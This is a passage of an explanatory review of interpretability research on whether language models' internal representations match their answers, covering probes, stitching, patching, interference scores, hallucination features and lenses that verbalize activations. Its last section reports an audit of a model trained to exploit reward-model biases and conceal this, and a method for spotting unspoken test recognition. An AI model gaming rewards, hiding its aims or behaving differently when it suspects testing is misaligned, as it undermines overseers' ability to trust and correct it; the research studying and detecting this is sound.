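| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training fixed the poor answers but changed little on plain statements about diverse facts, where the answers were already nearly as good as the probes. The figures for the Gemma base models are uncertain because those models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

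A second probe, trained on plain statements and applied to negated ones, suggests what had gone wrong. In the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, it ranked the negated statements backwards, as though the "not" were missing. Poulis and colleagues' probes did the same in the early layers of Llama. After the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly. So this training had changed how the models represented truth at that position as well as improving the readout, even though probes trained on negated statements were perfect throughout.

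Laubrock searched two sets of fine-tuning data. Both contained thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, but he found none about authorship. This fits the idea that post-training improves the kinds of judgment it includes examples of, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

### Locating the change in the layers and in the prompt

A probe can show that answers and activations disagree, but not where the disagreement arises. Laubrock used model stitching to find the depth. Let $f_\ell$ be the first $\ell$ layers of one version of a model and $g_\ell$ the remaining layers of another version. The stitched model computes

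$$\text{output} = g_\ell\big(f_\ell(\text{text})\big)$$

This works without any conversion in between because both versions started from the same weights. If post-training had only changed the final steps toward an answer, the upper layers would determine how well a stitched model performs. The table shows $d'$ for Apertus, which has 32 layers. "Tuned" is the version after the first stage of post-training.

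| First 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | Authorship of textbook summaries | Negated statements (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.87 |
| Tuned | Tuned | −0.04 | 4.15 |
| Base | Tuned | 0.59 | 4.15 |
| Tuned | Base | −0.50 | 1.21 |

For the summaries, the first 8 layers determined the result. For the negated statements, using base layers for up to the first 8 layers did no harm. With 12 base layers at the bottom, the score fell to 1.33, and with 16 it fell to −0.94, so most of the repair depended on layers 9 to 16. Stitched models don't always score between the two models they combine. A model with only the first tuned layer, under 31 base layers, judged the summaries better than either original model, scoring 0.73. Stitching can show which layers' weights carry a difference into the other model, but a mismatch between the two parts can also affect the result.

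To find where in the prompt the difference arose, Laubrock used activation patching, inserting activations from one version of the model into the other version's run on the same prompt. In the authorship prompt, the text comes first, followed by the question and a cue for the answer. At layer 16, giving the base version of Apertus the tuned version's activations for the text left its $d'$ at 0.43. Giving it the activations for everything after the text lowered its $d'$ to −0.42, and the reverse swap raised the tuned version's from −0.04 to 0.41. So by the middle of the network, the difference lay in how the later positions had incorporated the text.

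In the lower layers, the results differ between the two models. The text activations carried part of the authorship difference in Apertus up to layer 12, but none of it in OLMo 2. For negated statements, inserting OLMo 2's tuned activations into its base model at layer 12, for only the statement's words, transferred 82% of the repair. This suggests that post-training had corrected the representation in OLMo 2, and that the base model's upper layers could already use the corrected version. In Apertus, the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%. The same apparent readout failure can therefore have different causes in two models of similar size.

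### What two thousand examples can change

Laubrock then tried to set the direction of the readout. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, alone or with about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. In one version, the added judgments had the correct authorship labels. In a second, he labelled the more formal texts "AI" regardless of who wrote them, and in a third, the labels were random. In a fourth, the judgments were about the texts' topics instead of their authorship. The table gives $d'$ for the answers, averaged over three runs.

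| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels | Topic judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Correct labels made the model much better at judging newspapers and textbooks but worse than chance at judging the chats. Results from probes trained on the chats hardly changed, at 1.32 compared with 1.42 in the base model, so the information was still in the model.

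If the model had learned to apply the cues of news to everything, its answers on individual chats should correlate with the scores of a probe for AI-written *news*, even where the probe is wrong. Laubrock fitted such a probe to the base model before fine-tuning. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. For a word-counting classifier trained on the same news, the correlation was 0.32, and the classifier added almost nothing once the probe's score was known. This is the most convincing result in the study because it predicts which mistakes the fine-tuned model makes from something the base model already represented.

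It doesn't explain the original decline, though. The official fine-tuning of OLMo 2 lowered $d'$ to about −0.5 on the newspaper and textbook texts, while fine-tuning it on 20,000 conversations of the same kind left $d'$ near zero. The study is a preprint by one author, who relied on AI agents to write the analyses. Others can't rerun the authorship experiments, because the students haven't been asked for their consent to publication and the other texts are confidential or under copyright. The newspaper segments come from only 14 articles, and the authorship patching covers two models. The negation experiments use public data and can be repeated with one script, so they deserve more weight than the authorship experiments until someone else collects German texts.

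### Grammar, and a question the model was never asked

Two studies from 2026 found a similar gap for grammar. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to separate ordinary English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On sentences that people had judged acceptable or unacceptable, the probe did better than the model's probability for the sentence. It did worse than probability on pairs that differed only in whether they made sense, so it doesn't just measure how odd a sentence is. The probe for Gemma-2-9B also worked on Swedish, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.66 for probability, and to a lesser degree on Russian and Chinese.

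Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used the simpler difference of averages on 25 models and found that the direction for one kind of grammatical error also worked for other kinds. As a control, they checked the token just before the error, where neither sentence is ungrammatical yet.

A sentence's probability measures how likely the text is, not whether it is grammatical, so this may not be another case of a representation that is better than the output. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is a common mistake, and a good predictor of text should assign it a higher probability than many correct but peculiar sentences. To show that the readout fails, one would have to ask the model whether the sentence is grammatical. However, Li and Kim cite Hu and Levy's 2023 finding that such direct questions underestimate what models can do.

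### Information the model has no use for

Grammar objects that in every result of this kind, the probe may have found information that doesn't affect the answer, like a probe on the unit $h_1$. A model has to track a chat's style to predict the next word, but that task gives it no reason to connect the style with the word "AI". If the model never made that connection, it had no representation of authorship to misread, only information from which it could have built one.

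Villuri and colleagues have the simplest reply in their own case, because their correction uses no probe and doesn't change the model's internals. The information must therefore have reached the model's output score. This reply doesn't work when the score is at chance or backwards.

Steering at the last position is a nearly circular test because the answer comes straight from that activation. Pushing the activation from the average for human text towards the average for AI text should reproduce whatever difference the answers already show. Across Laubrock's 25 tests, the predicted and observed differences had a correlation of 0.91.

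His patching results are better evidence, because they replace activations without choosing a direction. In OLMo 2, patching in the corrected statement activations repaired the base model's answers, which shows that its upper layers can use the truth of a negated statement if it is represented in the right form. It doesn't show that the base model used its own representation of that truth for anything. The fine-tuning results have the same limitation, since they show that a slightly different model can use the information.

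To test whether a model uses the truth information that a probe finds, one could take the base version of Apertus and swap activations along the probe's direction between a true and a false negated statement. One would then look at how the model continues text that depends on whether the statement is true, such as a teacher marking it right or wrong or the next speaker objecting, rather than at its answer to "True or false?" If those continuations change as they should, the model uses the information and goes wrong only on the direct question. If they don't change at any layer, even when the whole activation is swapped, the probe has probably found information that the model doesn't use.

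## Finding the inputs on which concepts interfere or misfire

Laubrock's news probe predicted which chats the fine-tuned OLMo 2 would misjudge, but it needed the activations for every chat. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict errors on questions that the model hasn't processed and that may not exist yet. A developer who can't afford to translate every fact into Russian could use these predictions to choose which facts to translate and test first. Predicting such errors is harder than explaining a known one, since someone who knows that an answer is wrong can usually find something odd in the activations.

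### Scoring a combination before testing it

The method builds on cross-talk, in which features with overlapping directions disturb each other's readings. If only a few features are active and there is no noise, an ideal decoder can recover all of them exactly, even when their directions are close together. But with some noise, close directions become hard to separate, and Lu and colleagues assume that real models have this problem.

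Their score is called compositional interference. If $S$ is the set of directions $a_i$ that stand for the concepts in a question, then

$$\mathrm{CI} = \max_{i\in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S,\ j\neq i}\big|\cos(a_i,a_j)\big|$$

The score is the largest sum of overlaps that any one direction has with the others, divided by the number of directions. For example, if three directions have overlaps of 0.6 (first and second), 0.2 (first and third) and 0.1 (second and third), their sums are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

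For a two-step question such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, the procedure is:

1. Ask the model the two simple questions, who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. Keep the pair only if it answers both correctly.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each simple question.
3. Subtract the average activation for prompts of the same kind. Otherwise the format and subject of the prompts dominate the angle.
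4. Compute the score for every pair, rank the pairs, and predict failure for those with the most interference.

Testers ask the model the combined questions only afterwards, to check the predictions. Lu and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the share of real failures among the flagged questions, averaged as more questions are flagged. A random ranking scores the model's overall failure rate, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

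| Model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The score helps in all three models, but only moderately. For Llama, about 13% of the flagged questions were false alarms on average, compared with 22% for a random ranking. The correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.21, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation between individual questions. Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of nearly 0.9, but only after averaging over groups of questions with similar scores, which removes most of the individual differences. In OLMo and Qwen, the questions at the very top of the ranking were not quite the hardest.

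The predictions also depend partly on the combined questions, because the researchers used the results on 10% of them to choose the layer. Without the third step of the procedure, Llama's PR-AUC fell to 0.778, just below the random ranking, and the correlation changed sign. Lu and colleagues explain this well. Within each group of similar questions, more interference still went with more failures, but the groups differed in both their typical scores and their difficulty, so pooling them hid the pattern.

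### The same fact in another language

A model may know the capital of Spain in English but fail to name it in Dutch. Lu and colleagues treat the Dutch question as a combination of a fact and a language. They represent the fact with the activation for the English question, and the language with the directions along which activations for ordinary Dutch text vary. The score measures how far the English activation lies along the Dutch directions.

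For Llama 3.2 3B, this ranking beat the random one in all ten languages. The gain was largest in Dutch, where PR-AUC rose from 0.219 to 0.419, and smallest in Korean, where it rose from 0.710 to 0.769. With Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, the ranking beat the random one in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language, 18 of them significantly. The exception was Chinese in Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen was trained on so much Chinese that it stores some facts directly in Chinese and has nothing to combine. That may be true, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

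Even in Dutch, on average, more than half of the flagged questions were false alarms. The flags are accurate enough for choosing which facts to translate first, but not for warning a user about a particular answer.

Predictions for whole topics, such as national capitals in Dutch, were less reliable. More interference correlated with significantly lower accuracy in only five of the ten languages, and in Vietnamese it correlated weakly with higher accuracy.

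Some facts may be hard in every language because few texts mention them, and the score might detect those facts instead of a conflict with Dutch. To check this, one could rank the Dutch questions by their overlap with the Korean directions. If that ranking predicted the Dutch failures equally well, the errors would have little to do with interference between the fact and the language.

### Geometry or training data

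To check whether the interference score only reflects how often concepts appear in the training data, Lu and colleagues trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial set of commands such as "jump twice" that the model has to turn into a sequence of actions. In 11 of 13 combinations of model size and training data, interference correlated more strongly with errors than the frequency of the concepts or of their pairings did. The relationship generally also held among commands with the same number of concepts, though it was weaker for the shortest ones. Some models turned "jump twice" into three jumps, which looks more like an error in how they represent "twice" than like interference.

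They then compared 75 models with the same design and training data but different random starting points. If overlaps inside a particular model cause its errors, its own scores should predict them better than scores from the other 74 models. When they ordered all 75 sets of scores from worst to best at predicting a model's errors, the model's own scores came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of what the score predicts here seems to be common to models trained on the same data. These models also got about 98.5% of commands right, which left few errors to predict.

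Lu and colleagues predict errors in advance, but their evidence is correlational. OLMo's training data are public, so someone could count how often each fact occurs and check whether the score still helps predict errors among equally common facts. Showing that interference causes the errors would also require reducing the overlap between two concepts inside the model and checking whether the model then answers the combined question correctly.

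### A familiar name and an invented answer

The evidence about causes is much better for hallucination, a common fault in which a model invents an answer, for example about an obscure basketball player, instead of saying it doesn't know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

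They asked the base models for facts about players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoder dictionaries for entries with a large difference

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names on which the entry is active. To find general entries, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four kinds of name. The best were in the middle layers. One entry is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

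The researchers then tested the entries on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As predicted, the "unknown" entries were active more often and the "known" ones less often. This shows that the signal carries over to new names, but it doesn't show that the signal predicts which answers a model will invent.

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, they asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so the edits could work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

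The researchers therefore also changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is stronger evidence because removing a direction that is normally inactive, like $h_2$ in the three-unit network, would have changed nothing. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The signal also seems to affect whether the model looks up facts. Some attention heads copy facts about a name to the last position and attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names.

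*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's assistant. The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward networks with a more readable approximation built from 30 million features, traced which features led to an answer, and tested the result by intervening in the original model. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and features for known names and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because his name activates the known-name features. The unknown name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model apologises instead of answering.

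When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the features for known answers in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of naming a sport. But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required unusually strong edits. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

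This mechanism can misfire when a model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several of the "known" features from the question about Jordan were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors. Activating the "known" features made it invent one.

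### From an explanation to a warning

Lindsey and colleagues explained the Karpathy error after it happened. Their experiments support the explanation well, but it is a single case, and they say that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Activity in the "known" features also wouldn't work as a warning on its own, because those features are active when the model correctly says that Jordan plays basketball. A useful warning would have to detect when the name is familiar but the model doesn't know the answer.

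Ferrando and colleagues come closest to this with a different dictionary entry, which responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information. They read it in the chat version of an older Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, just before the model began its answer. Among questions the model didn't decline, the entry separated later mistakes from correct answers with an AUC of 0.73. The entry does predict mistakes, but in more than a quarter of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, it was more active before the correct one. An inactive entry would be even weaker evidence, since absorption can keep an entry inactive on cases it should cover.

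A more decisive test could create the fault on purpose. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) located neurons that respond selectively to one person or thing, and found that switching off such a neuron can block a model's recall of facts about that entity without affecting others. Only some entities have a reliable neuron of this kind, and popular ones are more likely to. One could switch off the neuron for a famous athlete and check the "known" features before the model answers. If they are still active while the facts are inaccessible, we would expect an invented answer. If they are inactive too, we would expect the model to answer "I don't know this athlete." Repeating this for many names would show how often the features correctly predict invented answers and how often they give false alarms.

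### Final states that are too similar

A model may fail on some inputs even if it represents every concept in them clearly. A transformer predicts the next token from the final activation at the last position, so two prompts that produce exactly the same final activation there must get the same answer. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) shows how long, repetitive inputs can produce identical final activations.

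An invented case with one attention step shows the principle. Suppose that attention gives every token equal weight, that a marker at the start of the text has the value 0, and that every "1" after it has the value 1. After $n$ ones, the average is $n/(n+1)$. One more "1" changes it by only

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}-\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

which shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits. The last column shows what that format would store.

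| Number of ones | Exact average | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9091 | 0.9102 |
| 11 | 0.9167 | 0.9180 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9883 |
| 101 | 0.9902 | 0.9883 |

The model can tell 10 ones from 11, but not 100 from 101. Barbero and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for transformers with many layers. They compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. If information about position fades with distance, the final activations for the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows.

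They began with failures of Gemini 1.5, a leading model of 2024. When asked for the last element of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it started to answer "one" once the row reached only about 300 elements. It did much better when the zero came first. The argument explains this difference, because each position passes information only to itself and later positions, which gives earlier tokens more routes to the last position. In a two-layer model reading five tokens, the first token can influence the last position through any of the five positions in the middle layer, while the fifth token can do so only through the fifth.

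Gemini's errors also grew rapidly when it had to count ones, add them up or count how often a word appeared. For long sequences, its most common answer was 100, which suggests it was guessing a round number rather than counting. Asking it to break the problem into steps did not eliminate the errors.

A hint that the answer was "not necessarily a 1" considerably improved copying. Barbero and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt affects how much information is lost. But the correct answer was always zero, so a model that had lost all of the information could also have improved by switching to the only other digit in the sequence.

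If two inputs produce identical final activations but have different correct answers, the model must get at least one of them wrong. If the activations are merely close, the model may still get both right, because the last step might separate them. Matching activations also don't explain every counting error, because a model can miscount a sequence whose final activation is distinct, which would be a readout failure.

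Barbero and colleagues measured internal states in the open model Gemma 7B, but these copying and counting failures come from Gemini. To confirm the cause, one would find the sequence length at which the two activations merge in a single model and check whether that model's answers start to fail at that length. Running the same model at higher precision should then move the failures to longer sequences.

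The proof applies to any transformer that meets its assumptions, including recent ones. It doesn't determine the length at which a given model fails, so the figure of 300 elements for Gemini 1.5 is a poor guide to the models of 2026, which would have to be given the same tests. A newer model might also avoid the counting problem by writing a short program to count, but it would still have to copy the sequence into the program correctly.

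### Bible verses and decimal numbers

Some language models have incorrectly ranked 9.11 above 9.8. In 2024 the research lab Transluce linked this mistake in Llama 3.1 8B to neurons that respond to Bible verses and to the attacks of 11 September. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 9/11 comes after 9/8 when dates are written in the American style, so both associations favour the wrong number. When the researchers switched off the neurons for Bible verses, the model got the comparison right.

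This is a good candidate for an unrelated concept interfering with a simple task, but a corrected answer is weak evidence on its own. If a model gives two numbers nearly equal probability, many edits could change its answer. Researchers would need to switch off the same number of random neurons for comparison. They would also need to test pairs in which 9.8 is the smaller number, such as 9.8 and 9.9, because the model would get those wrong if the edit had merely made it more likely to answer 9.8. Pairs with the larger number second, such as 9.12 and 9.3, would reveal a bias toward whichever number comes first.

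The mistake could also have other causes. The model may be treating the numbers as software versions or manual sections, where 9.11 comes after 9.8, or it may be comparing 11 with 8 as whole numbers without associating them with any particular text. Pairs like 160.8 and 160.11 can help test these explanations. No book of the Bible has 160 chapters and no calendar has 160 months, so if associations with verses and dates cause the mistake, the model should make fewer mistakes on such pairs, and the neurons should be less active. If it makes just as many, the Bible neurons may only have been responding to the way the numbers look.

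## Whether internal states can be translated into words

A probe scores a concept chosen in advance, so probes would probably not have linked a question about decimals to Bible verses. Some newer tools describe an activation in words instead. They can reveal concepts nobody thought to test for, but a fluent description is easy to believe even when it is a guess.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

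Every language model already turns one activation into words, when its last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix to score each token. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied this step to the activations of earlier layers. The method is known as the logit lens:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and norm rescales the activation as the model does before its last step. The answer to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" depends on a spider that the prompt never names, so we hope to find "spider" somewhere in the middle layers.

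The logit lens works well in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier ones, because it assumes that every layer represents a word along the same direction as the last layer. A later method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. Because the map also learns which outputs usually follow from such an activation, it tends to produce the final answer and miss the intermediate concept, in this case the spider.

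Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure the map instead of training it. They calculate how a small change in an activation would change the final activations at the same position and all later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb E_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

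The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this map first and then the model's usual last step:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Suppose activations have two entries, and the last step uses the first entry to score "web" and the second to score "spider". At a middle layer the activation is (1, 0), so the logit lens returns "web". Now suppose raising the first entry at that layer by one adds 0.1 to the "web" score and 0.9 to the "spider" score in one prompt, and 0.3 and 0.5 in another. The averages are 0.2 and 0.7, so the J-lens returns "spider".

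Averaging over a thousand ordinary prompts separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In the question about legs, a stronger representation of "spider" also makes the model more likely to answer "8". The averaging mostly removes that side effect and leaves a tendency to say "spider" at some point.

This procedure gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than entries in an activation, so a weighted sum of enough of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that are sums of only a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the closest such sum to it. These components never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

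In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produces almost nothing but noise in roughly the first third of the layers and mostly shows the next token in the last few. The words of interest appear in the layers between.

### Swapping a word the model never writes

To test whether the model uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one for another. With $V$ for the pair of directions for "spider" and "ant", they compute how much of each the activation contains, swap the two amounts and leave everything else alone:

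$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. For example, the swap turns an activation with 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant" into one with 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider". This changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this one, with replacements picked at random, the swap produced the answer matching the replacement in 54% of trials on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

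Swapping the animals started to work about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number. If the direction for "ant" just contained some "6", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

The researchers also built a direction for each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that hint at the concept in different ways. They split this direction into its J-space component, which held only 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder, then repeated the swap on 90 questions.

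| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

Some of this contrast follows from the definition, because the lens selects directions that affect the output and leaves a remainder that affects it less. But the definition only concerns how strongly a direction makes the model say "spider". The swaps show that the same direction also determines how many legs the model reports, which the definition doesn't imply.

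Swaps also give evidence about fracture. The same swap from France to China correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as expected if all three questions draw on one marker for the country. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps put the right answer first, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated in cases where the original word was barely present in the lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in the same place along directions that don't match the number words.

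### What the lens leaves out

The same study has the best evidence that a model can use a concept that doesn't appear in the lens. The model continued eleven passages with lines of roughly constant length, and it broke its own lines at about the right place. In one of them, no number appeared in the lens, and swapping all counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, the model answered 46, and the swap changed the answer to 65. The model needed the count in both tasks, but someone who looked for it in the lens during the first would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't counting.

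A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the model's output. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language, and changed the famous author it suggested from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap.

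Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the J-space for reports and flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. They compare it to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, where information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it at once. Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They also point out differences from the brain, such as the model's lack of sustained recurrent activity. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, consider the case for a workspace inconclusive.

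Neel Nanda's commentary matters most for judging a model's concepts because he and two junior colleagues tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping words changed the model's reports, but only weakly. They replicated the multilingual tests but not the rhyme and arithmetic tests, perhaps because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. The two-step questions seemed to work at first, but swapping the final answers, as a comparison, worked better than swapping the unspoken step. Nanda suspects their questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose directions are closely related. He is convinced that models have some working memory for intermediate steps and that the lens approximates it. His data support the lens as a way to read Qwen more than they support the claim about silent reasoning, for which the evidence still comes mainly from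 Claude.

### Concepts of more than one token

The lens can only return single tokens. If a model has worked out "black hole", the lens may show "black", which would fit black coffee equally well. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extend the lens in two stages. They first take high-ranking tokens as possible beginnings and have the model complete each one, given the original prompt. They then test each candidate with a prompt that asks the model to keep it (for example, "black hole") in mind and continues with the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." They take what the candidate adds to the activations during that sentence as its direction, and score the candidate by how well this direction matches the original activation.

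The test used five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept without naming it. The right concept was among the top ten results for 36.6% of prompts on average when the first stage used the J-lens, and for 54.5% when it used a related method called the R-lens. An earlier method that relies on a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7%. A prompt counted as a success if the right concept made the top ten at any of the middle layers, so a tester who reads only one layer should expect lower rates.

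Most misses occurred because the first stage did not propose the right concept. When Gong and colleagues added that concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. So the method is much better at checking a suspected concept than at finding an unsuspected one, even though finding unsuspected concepts is the main reason to translate activations into words. The first stage also uses the prompt, so a good candidate may come from the text, and only the score is evidence that the activation contains the concept.

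In one example, a model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and to a contradictory one. The method described the model's internal state as "youngest person" for the first puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the second. If the second description is right, the model represented the contradiction but left it out of its answer.

### Describing an activation in sentences

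A list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study to produce full descriptions of its activations.

1. Record an activation $h$ from the model under study while it reads ordinary text.
2. Insert $h$ into the prompt of the first copy, the verbalizer, where a word's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
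3. Give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which outputs an activation $\hat h$.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

Without preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads the text and imagines what a model would be "thinking about" at that point. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

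$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations differ from the average by 0.5 in mean squared distance, and from their reconstructions by 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gave 0.6 to 0.8.

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and steer the model with the difference between the original and edited descriptions' activations. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, and the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A better test used a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked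 for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention any number. But the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The descriptions have also led to discoveries that others could confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

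### Audits, and beliefs that nobody can check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran a controlled audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had been trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during post-training, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. An AI auditor equipped with a verbalizer could trace the model's behavior to these biases without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

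This is impressive as an audit but weaker as evidence about the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held information about the Oxford study. It could have recognised a typical situation and supplied the explanation from memory. The result also depended on the choice of layer, since a verbalizer for a later layer named individual biases but not reward models.

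The same team looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They put the model's internal states at 50 random tokens from each transcript into words, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The measure can be used to compare two tests, but it doesn't show how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

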